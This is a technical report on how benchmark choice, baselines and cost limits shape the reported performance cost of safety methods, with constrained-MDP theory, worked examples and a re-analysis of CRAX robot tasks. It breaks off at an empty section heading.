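# How the choice of benchmark shapes the reported price of safety constraints

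## What the price of safety is and how it is reported

The price of safety is how much worse an AI system performs with a safety method than without it. Language model researchers usually call this the alignment tax or the safety tax. Its size affects which methods companies adopt. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from around the start of 2023, that firms in a competitive market cannot sustain a large tax unless someone enforces alignment standards on all of them, because customers who care about the lost capability will switch to a rival.

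Published estimates of how much safety training reduces a model's performance differ widely. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported "essentially no cost to performance" after training large language models on human judgements of which answers were helpful and which were harmful. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model built for step-by-step reasoning to refuse harmful requests, and its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.40% to 32.49%.

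The two results do not strictly contradict each other. The teams started from different models, trained them differently and chose different tests, and any of these could explain the gap. Before relying on either figure, a reader needs to know how much of the gap comes from the safety methods and how much from the tests.

### Benchmark, baseline and price

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of datasets and a metric that a research community has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The metric condenses performance into a single number. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) extends the definition to tests that include interaction with people. In robotics research, a simulated environment usually replaces the dataset.

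The unconstrained baseline is the system trained or run without the safety method. The absolute price is the baseline's score minus the safe system's score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax this way, as the difference between a model's scores on a given set of evaluations before and after safety training. A model's alignment tax therefore depends on which evaluations are used. The relative price is the absolute price divided by the baseline's score. Huang and colleagues report a loss of 30.91%, which is an absolute price of 30.91 percentage points and a relative price of about 49%.

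Expressing a drop in score as a fraction of the original score allows rough comparison between scores in different units, but the fraction depends on where the scale starts. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a fall from 60% to 40% is a loss of a third of the score but more than half of the model's margin above guessing. Rewards in simulated environments can be negative, in which case the fraction may be meaningless.

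Leike distinguishes three taxes that safety methods can impose. The performance tax is the capability lost relative to an unaligned baseline. The development tax covers researcher time, computing and payment for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between a raw model and one that is safe enough to release. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, took 5 to 20% of the resources used to develop GPT-3, its underlying model. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months; with the code already written, OpenAI could later repeat the process in about three. In this report, the price of safety means the performance tax alone. Other writers also use "tax" for more than lost performance. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry counts developer time and extra computing as well, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures a safety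 tax by how hard a method is to implement and how it affects general capabilities.

Leike also suggested expressing lost performance as the extra compute needed to make up for it. If the safer model must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer to match the baseline's score, the tax is 100%. This puts losses in different capabilities on one scale, but it works only where more attempts can recover what the model lost.

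### Three training approaches

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error against a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the violation cost, which counts unsafe events such as a robot entering a hazard zone. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard formulation:

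maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total violation cost, and d is the cost limit, the highest violation cost a safe policy may have. The safe set is all the policies that satisfy the inequality. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract a multiple of the violation cost from the reward, raising the multiple when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. Performance means total reward, which on a navigation task grows with the number of goals reached. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning, which ignores the violation cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, uses the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) as the baseline. In one illustrated episode, PPO went straight through the hazards and reached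 33 goals, while a constrained policy went around most of them and reached 31, a price of two goals, or about 6%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same method to a language model, using a reward based on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between answers and fit a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Developers train for safety through the comparisons. Bai and colleagues asked one set of workers to pick the more helpful of two answers, asked others to provoke the system and pick the more harmful one, and trained a single preference model on both kinds of data. They measured performance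 by taking the mean accuracy on seven standard language tests, with the raw language model as the baseline, and by separately asking workers which model's answers they preferred.

Refusal training is narrower. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a binary decision in which the model either treats a request as safe and complies fully, or treats it as unsafe and refuses. Performance can mean two different things. Huang and colleagues measured whether the model could still solve problems unrelated to harm. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, measured how useful the model remained on requests that touch on safety, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4. They averaged helpfulness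 only over answers already graded safe, so dangerous answers earn no credit for being useful, but two models' averages may cover answers to different prompts. Their controlled experiment compares refusal training with a newer safety method and holds the rest of the training constant. Because both models had safety training, the experiment measures the difference in helpfulness between the two methods, but not how much helpfulness either method loses compared with no safety training.

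Of these approaches, only safe reinforcement learning imposes an explicit constraint. RLHF penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, but the penalty applies whether the drift is towards harm or away from it. Its preference score lets helpfulness and harmlessness trade off against each other. Refusal training gives the model examples but sets no limit on how often it may fail. The newer method of Yuan and colleagues aims to make the model as helpful as possible within the safety policy, but it trains on the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so a severe violation receives no reward and a borderline one only a reduced reward. The answers that comply with the developer's policy can be called a language model's safe set, but nothing in the training guarantees that the model stays inside it.

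### What a reported price contains

A reported price is the difference between two imperfectly trained systems on an imperfect test. Let B be the baseline's score and S the safe system's. Let B\* be the best score any system could reach without the constraint, and S\* the best score any system could reach inside the safe set. Then

B − S = (B\* − S\*) + (S\* − S) − (B\* − B)

The term B\* − S\* is the performance lost even with the best safe policy. On one of the circling tasks in *CRAX*, the robot gets the most reward by orbiting at a radius outside the permitted boundary. PPO orbits there for a whole episode, while the constrained policy follows a tighter loop and gets less reward. Better training cannot remove this loss. On other tasks the term is zero. For example, refusing every request for a weapon does not lower a model's score on an algebra test if the model still answers every algebra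 question.

The term S\* − S is the shortfall of the training method. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting, which limits how far the policy may move in a single update, the reward of three safe methods on a block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. Treating the earlier scores as the price of safety would have blamed the constraint for a poorly chosen setting. The baseline uses the same underlying algorithm and has the same setting, so a fair comparison has to tune the baseline too. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the alignment tax to safety updates that overwrite what a model has already learned. Other causes they list include poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals, optimizer settings and the sensitivity of benchmarks.

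Because the term B\* − B is subtracted, a weak baseline lowers the reported price of safety, and a very weak one makes it negative. This problem is acute when the baseline is a raw language model. Leike notes that raw models are hard to use because they are not geared toward helping, and that in OpenAI's human evaluations people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. Training for both helpfulness and harmlessness can therefore gain more from the first than it loses to the second, and the reported price shows only the net effect. The baseline can also already include some of the price. Sun and colleagues define the tax against a pre-trained model but run their experiments on the "Instruct" versions of Qwen and Llama, which had already been through post-training. Any performance lost in that earlier training is missing from both scores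 they compare, so their measured tax leaves it out.

Measurement error also affects the reported price. Training runs differ by chance. When Tomilin and colleagues repeated theirs, the 95% confidence interval on a final score extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three runs and 22% with five, which is too wide to detect a true price of 6%. Language benchmarks have a different problem, saturation, in which the best systems score so close together that small gaps are weak evidence of a difference in ability. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) discuss this in *EvalSafetyGap* and cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had reached high or very high saturation. A system that breaks its constraint can also be mistaken for a safe one with a low price. One of the safe methods in *CRAX* stayed under the cost limit in only about a quarter of its task settings, and its reward in the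 rest doesn't measure the price of safety.

### Three explanations of the reported figures

A task is lenient if a system can reach a high score while staying well inside the safety constraint, even if the task is hard to learn. In *CRAX*, PPO ignored the violation cost and still stayed under the limit on two of the eight tasks at the lowest difficulty level, and on one of them it earned more than any safe method. It stayed under the limit on one task at the middle level and on none at the highest. Benchmark designers partly determine how lenient a task is when they set the cost limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) explains that researchers usually set the limit separately for each task so that it is neither too loose nor too tight. When the same study applied a limit of 20 to every task, rewards on two of them fell to near zero for all the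 methods it compared.

The hypothesis that simple or lenient tasks understate the price of safety motivates much of the work on this subject. Tomilin and colleagues observe that researchers long studied safe reinforcement learning mainly in low-dimensional worlds, such as flat grids, where a few numbers describe the whole situation. Avoiding a hazard on a grid may take only a short detour, which may not be available to a walking robot that must keep its balance while placing each foot safely. For language models, the parallel worry is that familiar tests don't measure the abilities that safety training damages. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of preference training in three models of seven billion parameters, warns that surface scores can rise while reasoning gets worse, though it leaves open whether the pattern holds at other sizes.

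The reported price may also be small because the actual price is small. Bai and colleagues interpret their own results this way for large models, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities from adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to the training data.

A third possibility is that the literature often overstates the price because researchers measure it with crude methods. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used the refusal data of Huang and colleagues but confined training to a small, low-rank change in the model's weights. The resulting models were about as safe as fully retrained ones and kept reasoning scores close to those of the original models. The experiment did not replicate that of Huang and colleagues, because it used smaller models, but full retraining of those same smaller models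 did reduce their accuracy on the same tests.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If lenient tasks hide the price, it should grow when researchers raise the difficulty or tighten the limit while keeping the method and baseline fixed. If the price is small, it should stay small under those same changes. If crude methods inflate it, a better method should reduce it on the same tests. The drop that Huang and colleagues observed counts against a simple version of the first explanation. The model lost nearly half its accuracy on mathematics problems, which are about as lenient as a test of refusal training can be, since solving them never requires a harmful answer.

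## When a constraint costs anything, in theory

A safety constraint lowers the best achievable score only if the best unconstrained policy would violate it, in which case the constraint is called binding. If that policy already stays under the cost limit, perfect training would reach the same score with or without the constraint. When the constraint binds, the loss in score depends on how tight the limit is, and in safe reinforcement learning the general shape of that dependence follows from the mathematics.

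### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode of H steps. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers usually multiply the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite.

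The constrained version also gives each step a violation cost c(s, a), and C(π) is the expected sum of these costs. A task with several kinds of harm has a separate violation cost and limit for each. Some papers reverse the sign and require a minimum safety score, which is an equivalent problem.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy with an expected violation cost of 20 satisfies a limit of 25 even if some of its episodes reach 50. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. A robot's torque limit is one example, because exceeding it once can damage the hardware.

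### How the best return changes with the limit

Let V(d) be the highest return of any policy whose violation cost is at most d. Raising d never lowers V(d), because every policy that was safe under the old limit is still safe under the new one. Once d reaches the violation cost of the best unconstrained policy, V stops rising, since no policy does better than that one. (If several policies tie for best, the one with the lowest violation cost sets this point.)

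Between the tightest feasible limit and that point, V is concave, so each further unit of permitted violation adds no more return than the unit before it. Suppose a fair coin, tossed before each episode, decides whether to follow the best policy under a limit of 10 or the best under a limit of 30. The average violation is then at most 20, and the average return is halfway between the two policies' returns. The best policy under a limit of 20 must do at least as well as this mixture, so V(20) is at least the average of V(10) and V(30). The same argument works for any two limits and any weighting of the coin.

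*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that V is concave for continuous states and actions and any number of constraints. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Return and constraint violation are both linear in this measure, and any weighted average of two policies' measures is the measure of some third policy, so a single policy can replace a coin flip between two. With finitely many states and actions, finding the best safe policy becomes a linear programme. The best value of a linear programme changes piecewise linearly as one of its bounds moves (*Sensitivity Analysis*, in the manual for the MOSEK optimisation package), so V is a chain of straight segments.

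Because V(d) is concave, the price with perfect training, which is the best unconstrained return minus V(d), rises faster and faster as the limit tightens. An evaluator who measures the price at two loose limits and extends a straight line to a tighter one will therefore never overestimate the price there and will often underestimate it.

### A worked example with three policies

Suppose a robot has three policies. The cautious one has a return of 40 and a violation cost of 5, the middle one 90 and 20, and the fast one 100 and 50. The robot can mix them by choosing one at random before each episode.

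| Cost limit | Best mixture | Best safe return | Price of safety | Gain per unit of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1/3 cautious, 2/3 middle | 73.3 | 26.7 | 3.33 |
| 25 | 5/6 middle, 1/6 fast | 91.7 | 8.3 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 1/2 middle, 1/2 fast | 95 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 50 | fast only | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowers return by 18.3 points, while loosening it from 25 to 35 raises return by only 3.3. For the same robot and task, a designer who picked a limit of 35 would report a price of 5%, and one who picked 15 would report 27%. A straight line through the prices at 50 and 35 would predict a price of 11.7% at 15, less than half the true figure.

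Without mixing, a limit of 15 leaves only the cautious policy, and the price is 60 instead of 26.7. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, point out that allowing only deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole gap between the best policy and the worst. But an agent needs only a little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With a single constraint, the agent needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

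The mixture also meets the limit of 15 only on average. Two in three episodes follow the middle policy, which has an expected violation cost of 20. If every episode's policy had to meet the limit on its own, the price would return to 60.

### The shadow price and the Slater margin

The last column of the table is the shadow price, the slope of V at the current limit. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret it as the return an agent gives up to reduce its violation cost. It is also the ideal multiple of the violation cost to subtract from the reward in training. At a limit of 25, the multiple is 1/3. The middle and fast policies then both score 83.3 (90 − 20/3 and 100 − 50/3), while the cautious policy scores 38.3. Adding back 1/3 of the limit gives 91.7, the best safe return. Paternain and colleagues proved that this equality holds in general if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly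 below the limit, so in principle penalties can replace hard limits without any loss of return.

In practice, the tie between the middle and fast policies causes trouble. If the multiple is slightly smaller, the fast policy wins, at twice the permitted violation cost. If it is slightly larger, the middle policy wins, which leaves 5 units of the limit unused and gives up 1.7 points of return. No multiple singles out the 5/6 and 1/6 mixture. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) analyses an algorithm that deals with this by returning a random mixture of the policies from all its training rounds. A benchmark that scores only the last policy can report either a violation or an inflated price, depending on when training stopped.

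The Slater margin ζ limits how large the shadow price can be. It is the distance between the cost limit and the violation cost of the safest available policy. Call that policy π₀, so that C(π₀) = d − ζ. If a designer lowers the limit from d to d − ζ, π₀ is still safe, and the best safe return can't fall below J(π₀). The whole reduction therefore loses at most V(d) − J(π₀), or at most (V(d) − J(π₀))/ζ per unit on average. Because V is concave, its slope at d is no steeper than its average slope over the stretch just below d. The shadow price λ therefore satisfies

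λ ≤ (V(d) − J(π₀)) / ζ

*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) states the same bound for any policy that stays strictly below the limit, with that policy's margin in the denominator. In the robot example at a limit of 15, the cautious policy gives a bound of (73.3 − 40)/10 = 3.33, which equals the shadow price. At a limit of 25, it gives (91.7 − 40)/20 = 2.58, nearly eight times the shadow price. The middle policy has a margin of 5 at that limit and gives (91.7 − 90)/5 = 0.33, which again equals the shadow price.

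The bound is only an upper bound, so a thin margin allows a high shadow price but doesn't guarantee one. If the cautious policy had a return of 84 instead of 40, the shadow price between limits of 5 and 20 would be 0.4 however close the limit came to 5. Tightening the limit reduces return sharply when the safest policies have much lower returns than slightly riskier ones. That could explain why a uniform cost limit of 20 nearly eliminated the reward on two tasks, although training methods that fail under tight limits would produce the same pattern.

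A rule that something must never happen sets the limit on unsafe events at zero. The number of unsafe events can't be negative, so no policy can be strictly below that limit. The Slater margin is therefore zero, and the bound gives no information. The rule may still reduce reward very little, for example when it forbids a single action that has an equally good substitute, but the margin can't guarantee this.

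### More dimensions or more constraints

Simple tasks may understate how much performance safety constraints sacrifice, partly because they have few dimensions. A robot with many joints seems likely to lose more performance than an agent on a flat grid. A small geometric model, devised for this report as an illustration, separates the effect of the number of dimensions from the effect of the number of constraints.

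Let an action be a point x in the n-dimensional unit ball, the set of all points at distance at most 1 from the centre. The reward is the component of x along a direction θ, chosen uniformly at random. Without constraints, the best action is θ, with a reward of 1. Suppose there are k constraints, each of which rules out half the ball, and their boundaries pass through the centre at right angles to each other. With suitable coordinates, the constraints require the first k coordinates of x to be at least zero.

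The best safe action keeps every coordinate of θ that the constraints allow, replaces the forbidden negative ones with zero, and rescales the result to length 1. Its reward is the length of θ after the replacement. The squared coordinates of θ add up to 1, so each accounts for 1/n on average. Each constrained coordinate is negative half the time, and replacing it then removes its square, for an average loss of 1/(2n). With k constraints, the expected loss in squared best reward is

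k / (2n)

With two dimensions and one constraint, the loss is 1/4, which corresponds to a loss of about 18% in the reward itself. With 200 dimensions and one constraint, the loss is 1/400, or about 0.1% in the reward. With 200 dimensions and 200 constraints, it is 1/2, or about 29% in the reward. Adding dimensions alone reduces the loss, because a random goal then points mostly along directions that the constraint doesn't restrict. The loss increases with the number of constraints per dimension.

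The calculation is a simple case of a general theory. In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) define the statistical dimension of a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. It is the average squared length of the point in the cone nearest to a vector of n independent standard normal numbers. Dividing it by n gives the expected squared best reward in the model above. When all n coordinates must be nonnegative, the statistical dimension is exactly n/2, which agrees with the loss of 1/2. *Gaussian Phase Transitions and Conic Intrinsic Volumes* (2014) derives this value from the cone's symmetry.

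The same theory covers constraints that point in random directions instead of at right angles. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that a randomly rotated cone and a fixed one switch abruptly from almost never sharing a direction to almost always sharing one as the sum of their statistical dimensions passes the dimension of the space. For k random half-spaces whose boundaries pass through the centre of an n-dimensional ball, the switch comes at k = 2n. With fewer constraints, some direction of movement almost certainly remains safe, and with more, the only safe action is usually to stay at the centre and earn nothing. In 200 dimensions, the exact probability that some direction remains safe is more than 99.999% with 300 constraints and less than 0.001% with 500.

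A lenient constraint reduces performance even less in high dimensions. Suppose a single constraint requires the first coordinate to be at least −0.3 instead of at least zero. In two dimensions it still rules out the best action for about 40% of random goals. In 200 dimensions it does so for fewer than one goal in 100,000, because a random direction rarely has a component that large along any one axis. The reported price could therefore fall when a benchmark adds joints to a robot but keeps one lenient constraint, because the constraint would rarely bind.

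The model's weakest point is its assumption that the goal and the constraints are independent. If a half-space rules out exactly the direction of the reward, the best safe reward is zero whether n is 2 or 200. Benchmark designers often create this conflict on purpose, as in the circling task described earlier. In those benchmarks, the number of dimensions does little to predict how much reward is lost to the constraints.

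*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a toy model with a similar structure for language models. Developers correct each new failure they detect as the language model grows, and every correction uses up some of a capability budget. The share left over is 1 − burden/capability, where burden is the total used by corrections. This share rises with scale if the burden grows more slowly than capability, and shrinks if it grows faster. As with k/n, the result depends on a ratio rather than on size alone. The paper calls the budget conceptual, since real corrections don't reserve fixed parts of a network, and leaves the burden's growth rate to be measured.

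### Long tasks and the size of the safe set

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If a randomly chosen step is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a random plan of 10 steps is safe with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. For 1,000 steps the probability is about 0.00004. Safe plans are therefore rare on long tasks, but a safety constraint may still reduce performance only slightly, because the reduction depends on how good the best safe plan is.

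Suppose each step offers 100 actions with rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00, and exactly one of them, chosen at random, is unsafe. An agent that knows which one is unsafe takes the best action 99% of the time and the second best otherwise. It loses 0.01 on one step in a hundred, which is 0.01% of the total reward. The percentage is the same for 10 steps as for 1,000, even though the share of plans that are safe falls from 90% to 0.004%. If instead the unsafe action is the only one that earns any reward, the agent loses all of the reward even though 99% of actions are safe.

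*The Alignment Trap* (2025) calculates that the fraction of policies that are perfectly safe shrinks as 2^(−2ⁿ), where n is a model's capability in bits. The fraction is 1 in 16 for n = 2 and 1 in 65,536 for n = 4, and the paper treats finding a perfectly safe policy at larger n as practically impossible. The formula equals the chance of getting the one right answer in each of 2ⁿ situations by tossing a coin. But training doesn't pick policies at random, and a single general rule can give the right answer in many situations at once. The fraction also doesn't measure how well the best safe policy performs. A separate theorem in the paper is more relevant to how much performance safety takes away, since it holds that improving capability generally works against safety once capability is high. Its proof sketch rests on the idea that capability benefits from broad patterns while safety depends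 on sharp exceptions. This is plausible for some rules, but it doesn't establish how much performance the exceptions take away.

The rarity of safe plans does matter for an agent that makes mistakes. An agent that chooses an unsafe action on 1% of its steps will finish a 1,000-step task safely about once in 23,000 attempts, however good the best safe plan is. Paternain and colleagues bound a related effect for neural-network policies. If a network matches an intended policy to within ε in every state, the time it spends in each state and action can differ from the intended amounts by up to ε/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. A long horizon can therefore widen S\* − S, the shortfall of the trained system, while leaving B\* − S\* almost unchanged.

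### What it takes to learn a safe policy

Results on learning address that shortfall by counting how much experience an agent needs to come close to the best safe return. The amount depends heavily on whether the limit is strict. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies problems with finitely many states and actions. If the final policy may exceed the cost limit by a small amount ε and fall short of the best safe return by the same amount, their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This matches the proven minimum for learning without a constraint.

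If the final policy must not exceed the limit, the experience needed grows by a factor of (H/ζ)², to H⁵/(ε²ζ²), again times states and actions. With a margin of 5 violations, the factor is 4 for episodes of 10 steps and 40,000 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The factor depends only on the ratio of episode length to margin, so it stays the same if the two grow in proportion.

The shadow price explains the factor 1/ζ². An agent can only estimate its violation cost, so to be sure of meeting the limit it has to aim for a tighter one. The return it gives up is at most the amount of tightening times the shadow price, which can be as large as a constant divided by ζ. To keep the loss below ε, the agent can therefore tighten the limit by only about εζ. Wei and colleagues use εζ/32. This works only if the estimates are accurate to about εζ, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square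 of the permitted error, which gives 1/(ε²ζ²).

A better algorithm can't remove this dependence on the margin. Wei and colleagues constructed a family of problems on which any method that reliably finds a strictly safe, near-optimal policy needs a number of samples that grows as 1/(ε²ζ²), even if it can query a simulator about any state. Halving the margin ζ therefore quadruples the requirement. When small violations are acceptable, the number of samples their algorithm needs doesn't depend on the margin in this way.

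The Slater margin measures how far below the limit a policy can keep its violation cost. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) describes it as a measure of the size of the feasible region, but it doesn't measure the share of policies that are safe. In the example with 100 actions per step, safe plans are extremely rare over 1,000 steps, yet a limit of 50 violations would leave a margin of 50, because an agent that knows the unsafe actions can avoid all of them.

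Learning is harder still when the agent must stay safe throughout training. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues lets individual episodes break the limit. It guarantees only that the total excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, and episodes well under the limit can offset others that exceed it. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) requires the policy in every episode to have an expected violation cost within the limit. The agent starts with one policy known to be safe by a margin m, which may be much smaller than the Slater margin ζ. Rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

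The agent tries a promising policy whose violation cost is uncertain by mixing it with the known safe one. Suppose the limit is 25, the known policy has a violation cost of 5, and the new one might reach 50. The agent can use the new policy in at most 44% of episodes, because 0.44 × 50 + 0.56 × 5 is about 25. If the known policy has a violation cost of 24, the share falls to 4%, and the agent spends nearly all its episodes on the policy it already knows.

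Zuo and Stradi proved that over T episodes the total return lost, compared with always using the best safe policy, must on some problems be at least proportional to

√T/ζ + 1/(mζ)

and they gave an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. For the second term, they consider two problems that differ only in which of two high-reward actions is the safe one. A policy that is safe in both problems can use these actions with a probability of only about m/ζ. Each use provides information proportional to ζ², so an episode provides about mζ, and the agent needs around 1/(mζ) episodes to find out which problem it faces. Until then it earns the lower return of its starting policy.

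The first term grows with T and the second doesn't, so the handicap of a barely safe starting policy eventually stops mattering. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at T = 1/m², which is a million episodes when m = 0.001. The average loss per episode eventually shrinks towards zero, but a benchmark gives the constrained method and the baseline the same fixed training budget. On tasks with a thin margin, tightening the limit can therefore raise the reported price in two ways, by lowering the best safe return and by leaving the trained policy further from it. The lower bounds describe the hardest problems among those with finitely many states and no prior knowledge of which actions are safe. On an ordinary robot task, a neural network that generalises from one hazard to the next may need far less experience.

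## Raising the difficulty within one safe reinforcement learning benchmark

*CRAX*, released in June 2026, lets researchers test whether the price of safety rises when a task gets harder while the robot, training methods and cost limit stay the same. Tomilin and colleagues built each of its eight tasks at three difficulty levels. At every level, they trained unconstrained PPO and seven safe methods, giving each method ten runs of 500 million simulation steps each. They call a policy safe if its violation cost averages less than 25 per episode.

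The safe methods differ mainly in how they penalise violations. PPOCost subtracts a fixed multiple of the violations from the reward. PPOLag adjusts that multiple during training in the standard way, and PPOPID does so with a control rule meant to make it fluctuate less. P3O increases its penalty step by step while the policy is over the limit. FOCOPS makes only small updates that are expected to keep the policy within the limit. CRPO alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that reduce violations. PPOSauté gives the policy its remaining allowance as an input and penalises it once the allowance runs out.

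### The price at each level

The table shows what changes between levels and the relative price at each one. This report calculated the prices from the published scores. Each price is PPO's average reward minus the best average reward of any safe method that stayed under the limit, as a share of PPO's reward. A negative price means that a safe method earned more reward than PPO.

| Task | What changes from level 1 to 2 to 3 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
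|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider Lift | Feet a six-legged robot must keep off the ground: 2, 3, 4 | 1% | 20% | 99% |
| Point Circle | Boundary moves inwards; 0, 1, 2 hazards inside it | 10% | 31% | 55% |
| Walker Pathway | Largest gap between hazards: 6, 4, 2 metres | −11% | 28% | 61% |
| Humanoid Velocity | Speed limit: 1.41, 1.06, 0.71 metres per second | 55% | 70% | 65% |
| Humanoid Height | Height limit for the body's centre of mass: 1.30, 1.15, 1.00 metres | 7% | 35% | 29% |
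| Reacher Reach | Hazards around a robot arm: 4, 7, 10 | 14% | 8% | 39% |
| Point Push | Speed of the goal a block must reach: 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0% | 26% | 18% |
| Point Goal | Smaller goals; 12 passable hazards, then 8 passable and 8 solid, then 12 and 8 | 6% | −144% | −118% |

On seven of the eight tasks, the price is higher at level 3 than at level 1. The median price rises from 7% at level 1 to 27% at level 2 and 47% at level 3. Someone who tested only the easiest level would have concluded that the price of safety is low on most of these tasks. The exception is Humanoid Velocity, where the price is already 55% at level 1.

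The price rises steadily on only three tasks. On Reacher Reach it falls before it rises, and on Point Push and Humanoid Height it peaks at level 2. Some of this irregularity must come from training. A humanoid that stays under the level 3 ceiling of 1.00 metres also stays under the level 2 ceiling of 1.15 metres, so the highest reward it can safely earn can't be greater at level 3. Yet P3O, the best safe method at both levels, earned 2,753 at level 3 and 2,311 at level 2. Similarly, removing hazards from around the robot arm can't lower the highest reward it can safely earn, but CRPO earned 110 with four hazards and 187 with seven.

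The PPO baseline also varies between levels. On every task except Point Goal and Point Push, a higher level changes only what counts as a violation. PPO ignores violations, so it faces essentially the same problem at all three levels and should earn about the same reward. Its scores on Point Circle are 127.0, 127.2 and 127.5, but on Humanoid Velocity they are 5,376, 5,966 and 2,583. The low third score makes the price of safety on Humanoid Velocity look lower at level 3 than at level 2. If the baseline is instead PPO's best score from any level, the price on this task rises with each level, from 59% to 70% to 85%. The same correction raises the first two prices on Walker Pathway to 17% and 32%. On Humanoid Height it gives 7%, 56% and 47%, so the price still falls at level 3.

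Taking the best of seven safe methods also understates the price for a developer who has to choose one method in advance. Five different methods supply the best safe scores at level 1 alone. PPOLag, the method that most often stayed under the limit, has a median price of 38% at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 77% at level 3. Its price rises at each level on six tasks, including Point Goal, where it goes from 6% to 44% to 73%. The harder levels of Point Goal can therefore appear to show a large price or a large gain, depending on the method chosen.

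### How much of the price belongs to the constraint

At the hardest level of Spider Lift, the robot has to walk on its two middle legs. The five safe methods that met the violation cost limit of 25 earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO. Their violation costs were only 1.1 to 1.6, so their low rewards don't show that the constraint makes the task impossible.

Because the limit applies to average violation cost, a mixture of two existing policies could meet it and earn more reward than any method that did so. PPOSauté broke the limit on this task, earning 17.0 with a violation cost of 107.2. An agent that followed PPOSauté's policy in 22% of episodes and P3O's in the rest would have an average violation cost of 24.7 and a reward of about 3.8, which would lower the price from 99% to about 76%. This mixture would meet the benchmark's definition of safety, though it would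 hardly be a sensible way to run a robot, since about one episode in five would break the rule badly. The 99% therefore includes a large loss that comes from training rather than from the limit itself.

The sharp cutoff at a violation cost of 25 adds to the problem. At level 3 of Humanoid Velocity, CRPO earned 2,846 with a violation cost of 36.3, while the best policy under the limit earned 902. Mixing CRPO's policy with PPOCost's, which earned 887 at a violation cost of 1.5, would meet the limit on average and earn about 2,200. On Point Circle at level 3, CRPO missed the limit by 0.3. If it had counted as safe, the price of safety there would have been 47% instead of 55%.

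Tomilin and colleagues also tried two other training schedules on level 3 tasks. In one, the agent learned the three levels in order, with the same total number of steps. In the other, PPO trained without a constraint for the first half of the steps, and a safe method then took over its policy. Both schedules helped on Walker Pathway, where the policies trained directly had been too cautious and left part of the permitted violation unused. Learning the levels in order also helped on Humanoid Height and, for all methods but PPOPID, on Reacher Reach. Neither schedule improved on direct training on Point Goal, and on Reacher Reach most of the methods that took over PPO's policy ended above the limit. Where a new schedule raises safe reward under the same limit, some of the reward lost under direct training was due to the training schedule rather than the constraint.

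### Limits that do not bind

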